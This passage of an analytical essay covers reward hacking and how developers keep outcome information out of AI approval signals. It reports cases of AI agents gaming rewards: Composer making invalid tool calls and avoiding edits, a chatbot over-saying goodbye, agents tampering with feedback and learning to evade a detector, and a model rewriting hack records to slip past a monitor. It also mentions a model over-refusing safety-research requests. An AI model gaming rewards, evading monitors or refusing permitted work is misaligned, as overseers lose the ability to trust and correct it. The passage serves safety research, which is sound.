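Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model picked up this pattern, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. When hearts were given the highest weight, it said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. No overseer had decided that ending conversations was useful. As in the Camera Dropbox calculation, the score rose because of behavior that tended to accompany success.

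The company Cursor has made this loop much faster for its programming assistant, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, retrains the model, checks it for regressions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, users kept 2.28 percent more of the model's edits and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

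By March 2026, Cursor had reported two reward hacks by its model Composer. Composer uses tools to do things like read files, and the developers originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward again.

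Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to get away with in live training, because users who need working code will object, so each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. This argument is good for broken tool calls but weaker for flattery, which users reward. Cursor's repairs also differ from OpenAI's reweighting. Cursor's developers noticed a problem when the edit rate fell, but they decided for themselves which behavior was bad instead of rewarding whatever had improved a metric.

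Cursor expects its agents to work for hours before a user returns to judge the complete result. Its developers welcome this feedback because it would be clearer, though less frequent. Such feedback would also strengthen the incentive for multi-step hacks, because a single judgment would reward or penalize a long series of actions.

### How much information a choice can carry

Choosing between finished versions passes on far less information than training on users' reactions, and we can calculate a limit. If developers choose one of N versions and nothing else about the results reaches the next round, the choice carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Over K rounds with N_k versions in round k, the limits add up:

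$$\text{bits passed on}\le\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log_2 N_k.$$

Choosing among 32 versions passes on at most 5 bits, so twenty such rounds pass on at most 100.

A theorem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows what such a limit can guarantee. Suppose a bad event has a probability of at most β for any choice fixed in advance. If the choice among N options depends on the data, the probability is at most Nβ, because the probabilities for the N options can at most add up. After K rounds of such choices, it is at most N^K β.

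A little selection therefore can't make a very rare hack likely. If a hack would appear in one unselected project in a billion, choosing once among 32 versions raises its chance to at most 32 in a billion. But six such rounds pass on up to 30 bits, which raises the limit to 2³⁰ in a billion. That is slightly more than 1, so it no longer constrains the probability.

The number of bits doesn't measure harm. One bit is enough to choose a flattering version over a candid one, and if OpenAI's "handful" was eight versions, choosing HH passed on at most three bits. So few are enough because ordinary training readily produces flattery. A hundred bits would encode only about 12 characters of text, but they could settle a hundred yes-or-no questions about how an agent behaves.

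The limit also fails if developers do more than choose between versions. They may read the complaints, study which version won and why, or change the reward. A million labels that record whether a message got a heart can carry up to a million bits, 10,000 times as much as the twenty rounds of selection. OpenAI's thumbs data entered training as labels like these, so the limit did not apply to it.

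### Selection on a public leaderboard

Choosing the version with the best score can produce a high score even when all the versions are equally good. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They found that some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before Llama 4, so choosing one of them could convey up to 4.8 bits of information.

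To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The gap between the identical copies can only be noise. The error margins for the two different versions overlap, so some of their gap may be noise too. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the comparison of identical copies doesn't depend on their opinion of its rules.

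*The Leaderboard Illusion* also compares models trained with different amounts of Arena data. Raising its share of the training mixture from 0 to 70 percent increased the win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. This gain came from training on Arena results rather than using them to select models.

Developers have fewer real alternatives to choose from when the versions are similar. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions inflate the best score about as much as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. On another leaderboard, they examined 394 claims that one model was better than the one ranked just below it. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to support the claim, even before they allowed for hidden selection. A developer who picks the winner by such a margin is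 choosing almost at random, so the choice carries little information about what works.

When the score does carry information, choosing from more candidate replies brings more of whatever the score rewards. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a mental-health chatbot called Ash. At each turn, the system generated several candidates and chose the one with the best predicted effect on 26 measures of user behavior. In simulated conversations, the predicted share of users who would return rose by 1.00 percentage point with two candidates and by 3.74 points with 64. The gain was roughly proportional to log₂ of the number of candidates, with each doubling (one more bit per reply) adding about 0.55 points.

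With four candidates, choosing replies only by how likely the user was to agree achieved 95 percent of the full score's gain. But the simulated users wrote shorter messages and revealed less distress. Without the other measures, this could have looked like an improvement in their well-being.

The researchers then trained the chatbot with RL on the full score. Predicted retention rose by 7.41 points, about twice the gain from choosing the best of 64 replies. However, the replies grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content, and users disengaged more often. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a reward may be safe for choosing among replies but unsafe for training. These figures come from simulated users and a learned predictor, so the ranking of methods is more reliable than the size of the gains.

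### A reusable holdout

Developers who need to consult results repeatedly can limit how much they learn each time. A holdout is a set of data that they keep out of training and use to check the finished model. Once they make choices based on it, later versions can fit chance features of that data. Suppose they want at most a 5 percent chance that a success rate measured on random test tasks is more than one percentage point too high. Under a standard bound, they need about 15,000 tasks for a single check on unused tasks. If up to 100 bits of information from those tasks have already shaped the version under test, they need about 360,000.

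Dwork and colleagues used random data to demonstrate the problem. They generated 10,000 attributes for each example and assigned labels by chance, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. They used the holdout both to help choose attributes and to test the classifier built from them. With 500 attributes, the reported accuracy was over 63 percent.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. The original version compares results on the training data with results on the holdout, but the proof allows estimates from any source. Developers could therefore submit an overseer's forecast of how often a new version will succeed:

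1. The program compares the forecast with the version's success rate on the hidden tasks, adding a little random noise to the comparison.
2. If the two are close, it returns the forecast, and the developers learn only that it was about right.
3. If they are far apart, it returns the hidden success rate with some noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

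In the random-data experiment, this prevented the false result. A simpler version answers only yes or no and stops after a set number of failures. Twenty unrestricted answers could convey 20 bits, but if at most two can be failures, only 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 records are possible, or about 7.7 bits. An overseer who predicted outcomes well would use little of the budget, but frequent surprises would soon end access to the results.

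Thresholdout protects against chance patterns in the data but doesn't correct a bad metric. OpenAI's A/B tests were probably right about what users preferred. A fresh sample of users might well have liked HH too, and a reusable holdout would then have confirmed the preference. Thresholdout would be more useful for the sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised afterward. Developers who choose every new version by its score on the same test prompts may end up with a model that avoids flattery mainly on those prompts.

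## Decoupled approval and other ways to keep results out

A reusable holdout limits what developers learn from results, but they can still use what they learn to change the approval. Other barriers are meant to prevent this. Only decoupled approval, in which the overseer scores a different action from the one the agent carries out, has a mathematical guarantee. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues designed it in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) to stop agents from tampering with their own feedback, which is a narrower problem than outcome leakage.

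### Scoring an action the agent didn't take

Suppose an agent can press a button that adds 10 points to whatever score its overseer enters. Myopic training doesn't remove the incentive to press it, because the button takes effect before the score for that action arrives. The overseer could instead score each proposed action before the agent carries it out, but then the agent would have to wait for the overseer at every step.

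Decoupled approval avoids the wait. In each state s, the agent's policy produces two actions independently. The agent carries out one of them, a, and the overseer scores the other, the query k. Training then changes the policy's weights θ by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,\tilde d\,g,\qquad g=\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s),$$

where α sets the size of the update and d̃ is the approval for the query as it reaches the agent, after any tampering. The vector g is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make k more likely. A high score therefore reinforces the query, not the action the agent took.

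The guarantee needs an assumption about what tampering can do:

$$\tilde d=\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}.$$

Here δ is the overseer's true approval, s′ is the state after the agent carries out a, and c is the amount that tampering adds to the score in that state. This amount may depend on the action a but not on the query k that the overseer is scoring. Since a and k are independent, tampering raises the average score of every query equally. Its contribution to the average update is the average of c times the average of g. The average of g is always zero, because a policy can make some actions more likely only by making others less likely.

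In the button example, let honest work have a true approval of 1 and pressing the button 0, and suppose the agent presses it half the time:

| Action the overseer scores | Score if the agent has just taken that action | Average score with decoupling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Honest work | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |
| Pressing the button | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

Without decoupling, the button wins by 9 points. With it, honest work wins by 1 point, which is the true difference in approval.

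Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for queries about the same action. One example would be a message that persuades the overseer to value such messages. If the button added 10 points only to queries about pressing it, and the agent pressed it with probability p, those queries would score 10p on average and honest work would still score 1. Training would favor the button once p exceeded 0.1. Decoupling might therefore still work against self-aggrandizing actions that the agent rarely tries, as the researchers suspect, but they haven't proved this.

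### What the experiments found

The researchers tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks. The agent can change its own feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. In the main task, it collects small apples worth 1 point each and can unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

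| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL on feedback the agent can't change | 6% | 14.8 |

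Myopic optimization accounted for most of the improvement. Agents trained on approval without decoupling tampered only when they came across the blocks while collecting apples. Decoupling reduced tampering further. With the policy-gradient algorithm, which uses the update above, the rate fell to 6 percent, the same as for an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. The remaining tampering was therefore probably accidental.

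Most of the agents trained for about 100 million steps. No person could have scored that many actions, so the researchers used a simulated overseer. Each figure is an average over only two runs.

### Why it doesn't cover approval computed from outcomes

The simulated overseer took its scores from a network already trained on the task by ordinary RL with the true rewards. Its approval for an action was the network's estimate of the future reward, minus the average estimate across all available actions. The approval therefore already came from outcomes, and decoupled training taught the agent to follow it, which was harmless because the rewards were correct.

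Decoupling guarantees only that the agent learns to maximize δ, whatever information δ contains. If the overseer's network had learned from the measured reward in Camera Dropbox, δ would be highest for blocking the camera. Decoupling would protect δ from tampering, but the agent would still learn to block the camera. Decoupling also would not have helped in the loan experiment, where a slanted summary steers the frozen model the same way whether or not anyone uses the summary for a real decision.

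Uesato and colleagues note that approval should ideally reflect how well an action would turn out under the agent's current policy, so approval has to be updated as the agent changes. They see this mainly as a practical difficulty for human overseers. But if developers used measured returns to make these updates, they would be doing the repeated refitting that turns MONA into ordinary RL.

Decoupling makes hindsight ratings harder, because an action the agent never took has no outcome to show the overseer. Foresight ratings also take more effort, because the overseer has to imagine what the action would have led to.

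### Freezing the approval model

Developers can stop updating an approval model so that later results can't change its scores. If the overseer is an AI system, freezing it also prevents it from learning which actions tend to work.

A frozen model keeps whatever it learned before the freeze. A reward model trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels will keep crediting steps that led to correct answers, and an AI overseer that learned other tasks through ordinary RL may favor whatever succeeded there. A frozen overseer can also read about results in its input, such as when the task history includes an agent's notes on what worked last time. Freezing also doesn't prevent selection between runs, which occurred in the population-based example with trivial tests even though the approval never changed.

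However, the approval model becomes less accurate when the agent's behavior moves away from the model's training data, as happened with the frozen reward model in the PRIME experiments. The agent can then learn to exploit the model's errors. Developers could stop training before that happens, but they would give up some of the agent's potential improvement.

### Retraining on fresh foresight ratings

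Overseers can instead rate the latest agent's actions in advance, and developers can retrain the approval model on these ratings alone. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested something close to this with a chatbot's answers in place of an agent's actions. They ran four rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The current chatbot, a small model with 410 million parameters, wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
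2. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters and chose the better answer from each pair.
3. A much smaller reward model learned to predict these choices.
4. The chatbot trained for 6,000 steps to increase its score from the smaller model.

Overoptimization occurs when the smaller model's score keeps rising but the simulated rater's score stalls or falls. In the first round, the rater's score dropped below zero once the chatbot had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, on a standard measure of how much two models' answers differ. By the fourth round, chatbots that restarted from the original weights each time still had positive scores at that distance. Developers who froze their approval model after one round would risk the drop seen in the first round.

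The gap between the two scores shrank with each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every variant tested.

The best way to combine the data was to train each new reward model on the ratings from every round so far. This did better than using only the latest ratings or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, although the training set was four times as large by the last round. Restarting the chatbot from its original weights each round also helped. When the researchers continued from the previous round's chatbot, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered.

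These results come from a favorable case, because the simulated rater never saw the consequences of an answer and never changed. Each round of ratings could only bring the smaller model closer to a fixed standard. Human overseers might learn between rounds which version customers preferred and start to approve of the way it answers. The approval model would then predict their ratings more and more accurately while those ratings increasingly reflected outcomes. Wolf and colleagues wouldn't have detected this, because they treated the rater's score as the truth.

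Fresh foresight ratings prevent developers from fitting approval directly to returns, but outcome information can still enter through what overseers learn and which runs developers keep. Overseers must also provide new ratings in every round, and they may find the agent's work increasingly hard to judge.

Pooling the ratings also helps here because the earliest ones were made before anyone had seen this agent's results. But if each round adds the same number of ratings, those early ones make up only a quarter of the data by the fourth round.

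### Hiding outcomes from raters

To judge the next action in a long task, the overseer needs to see what earlier actions led to. Developers can still keep hindsight from affecting the ratings by having overseers rate the steps in order and locking each rating before revealing what happened next. They could also assign different people to investigate results and to rate actions.

Hiding outcomes from the overseer blocks outcome bias in the rating of the current action, but the overseer still remembers earlier episodes. Replacing overseers regularly would help, but new ones would lack the experience needed to recognize a useful email to a bolt supplier. Hiding outcomes also doesn't stop developers from refitting the approval model to returns after collecting the ratings, or from choosing between finished agents by their results.

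These methods of keeping results out also exclude useful evidence, such as the kind that made the shopping chatbot more honest, unless someone who has seen the outcome chooses what to reveal.

### Using results only to stop a run

Developers could also keep results out of training and use them only to audit an agent, stopping the run or refusing to release the agent if the audit finds a problem. If they then abandon the project, the result can't affect any later agent. But they will usually try again, and the audit results then determine which agent they release.

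Suppose 20 percent of runs produce an honest agent, 70 percent produce one with a hack that the audit catches, and 10 percent produce one with a hack that the audit misses. With a single run, the chance of releasing a hidden hack is 10 percent. If the developers repeat the run until an agent passes, it rises to

$$\frac{0.10}{0.20+0.10}\approx 33\%.$$

The audit is still worth having, because without it 80 percent of the released agents would contain a hack. But every hack that gets through is one the audit can't detect. This happens even if the developers change only the random seed between attempts. If they also adjust the training after each failure until the audit passes, hidden hacks may become more common than the original 10 percent.

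Training directly against an audit is even more dangerous. In REALab, an ordinary RL agent that had not trained against the tampering detector set it off in 98 percent of episodes. Uesato and colleagues then trained a new agent, penalizing it for detection and ending any episode in which the detector fired. This agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46 percent of episodes.

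Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a related test of the monitor that looks for reward hacks during training. The company asked the model to rewrite records of hacks that the monitor reliably caught, to make them harder for the monitor to notice. With one attempt per hack, no rewrite scored below the monitor's threshold for a severe problem. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model succeeded for about 40 percent of the hacks. Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train against this monitor. Retrying a whole training run also gives far less detailed feedback than the model received in this test. Still, the result gives developers a reason to limit how often they retry against the same audit.

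A limit on retries could waste a lot of work, since each failed run may take months. Developers could allow more retries if they audited each new attempt with tests they hadn't used before. Context swapping might also weaken selection between runs, but only for tasks that agents can easily take over from one another.

### Requiring a mechanism

Under the remaining barrier, a result can start an investigation but can't directly change the approval. Before raising or lowering the approval for an action, someone has to explain why the action helps or harms, and justify that explanation without relying on the result that prompted it. In the case of the network defender whose alarms stopped after the log entries disappeared, someone would stage a harmless attack to see whether the detector still worked. Using a test the agent can't influence also brings the overseer's learning closer to being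 uninfluenceable.

Anthropic describes a similar rule, under which it tries to fix subtle alignment problems only once it is confident about their cause. When one of its models refused too many requests for help with AI safety research, the company traced this to an imbalance in its safety datasets, which made the model refuse prompts written in a certain style. It confirmed that the style affected refusals and corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests. Fixes for blackmail by AI agents took several months to develop. The company has deliberately left some problems unfixed, such as models reporting wrongdoing on their own initiative, because it hadn't investigated the causes thoroughly enough.

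It also uses separate data for finding a problem, testing fixes and training. Developers don't use the audits and monitors that first revealed the problem while they work on a fix. They try their fixes on a simple test that reproduces the problem, and the training data for the fix comes from a third source. A fix that only games the simple test can therefore still fail the original audit. But if developers respond to that failure by trying again, they are once more selecting fixes by their results.

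Requiring a mechanism stops an action's approval from rising just because success followed it, but a plausible false explanation can still raise it. Suppose that, of 100 actions with surprisingly good results, 20 are good and 80 exploit an error in the metric. If reviewers accept 90 percent of the true explanations and 10 percent of the false ones, they will raise approval for 18 good actions and 8 hacks. About 31 percent of the increases would then be mistakes, compared with 80 percent if every good result raised approval. An agent that is better at writing explanations than its reviewers are at checking them could increase that share.

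Under this rule, reviewers will reject actions that work for reasons nobody can discover, which is the drawback Christiano identified. Results can still have an influence through selection if developers demand an explanation before changing the approval but release whichever agent performs best.

### How well a laboratory has kept signals apart

Each of these barriers depends on people and software following it consistently. No developer appears to have published figures on how much outcome information leaks into approval, but Anthropic has disclosed failures of a comparable separation. Its models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the company generally tries to keep this text away from the code that computes rewards. If training rewarded or penalized the reasoning, a model might learn to leave out whatever its monitors look for.

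In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. These episodes covered tasks done through a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The error had also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed the models' reasoning, but thought it might have affected their ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. The company checks its training environments for other faults before using them, and said these checks had caught many problems but not all.

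The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes estimates that the company published in August for the share of training episodes with leaked reasoning:

| Model | Episodes with leaked reasoning |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the one from April, but the two may not count the same thing. According to the same quotation, the company thought it had removed almost all sources of the leak, then found more when it analyzed its training further. So it discovered the leaks across several training runs, after models had already learned from the affected episodes.

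*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that simple checks would probably have caught the larger error earlier. Redwood suggests reading the exact input to the reward code in 100 randomly chosen episodes. If 8 percent of episodes leak, the chance that all 100 are clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02 percent. But an earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01 percent of episodes, most of them near the end of training. A sample of 100 would have had at most a 1 percent chance of including an affected episode, and a 95 percent chance would have required a sample of at least about 30,000.

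Redwood Research also points out that preserving readable reasoning was not a top priority for Anthropic, so these failures may not show how carefully the company protects the parts of its safety plan that it considers more important. But outcome information should be harder to keep out than reasoning text, which sits in a marked part of the record where a program can remove it. Outcome information has no such label and may reach the approval through a customer's reply, an overseer's memory or a developer's choice of which run to continue.

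A signal's effects can spread even when the separation is built correctly. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* reports that penalizing a property of a model's answers can also suppress that property in its reasoning, even though the penalty is applied only to the answers. An AI overseer trained on results in one task and asked for foresight ratings in another could pick up outcome information in a similar way, but nobody appears to have tested this.

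Redwood Research proposes another check, in which developers would change the reasoning text in a record, leave everything else the same, and see whether the reward changed. This would adapt well to approval, where developers could look for outcome leakage by changing only the recorded outcome of an action and seeing whether its approval changed. With an approval model, they could run this check on thousands of actions automatically. With human raters, it would repeat the design that Caplan and colleagues used with anesthesiologists. It would reveal approval that depends on the current action's outcome, but not what an approval model or overseer had already learned from earlier outcomes.
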